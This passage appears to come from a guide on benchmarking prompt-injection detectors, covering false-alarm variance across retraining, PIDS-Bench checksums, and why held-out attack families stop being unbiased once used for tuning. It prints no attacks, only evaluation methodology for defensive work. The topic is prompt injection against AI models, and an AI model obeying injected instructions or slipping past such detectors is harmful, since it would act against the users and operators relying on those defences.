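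The fixed set should include harmless messages too. Shire and Kim trained their best detector five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Its F1 score had a standard deviation of only 0.0008, but its false-alarm rate on their own harmless prompts had a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points. Routine retraining could therefore make a detector raise many more false alarms without visibly changing its F1 score. PIDS-Bench has a checksum for each file, so testers can confirm that they are using the same texts as before.

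A developer who adjusts a defence until it no longer fails against a library of known attacks has, in effect, trained on that library. Testing on attack families held out of this process gives a better estimate of how the defence handles new attacks, but only until the developer uses those results to change the defence. The held-out attacks then belong with the regression tests, and the next estimate needs attacks the developer has not used.
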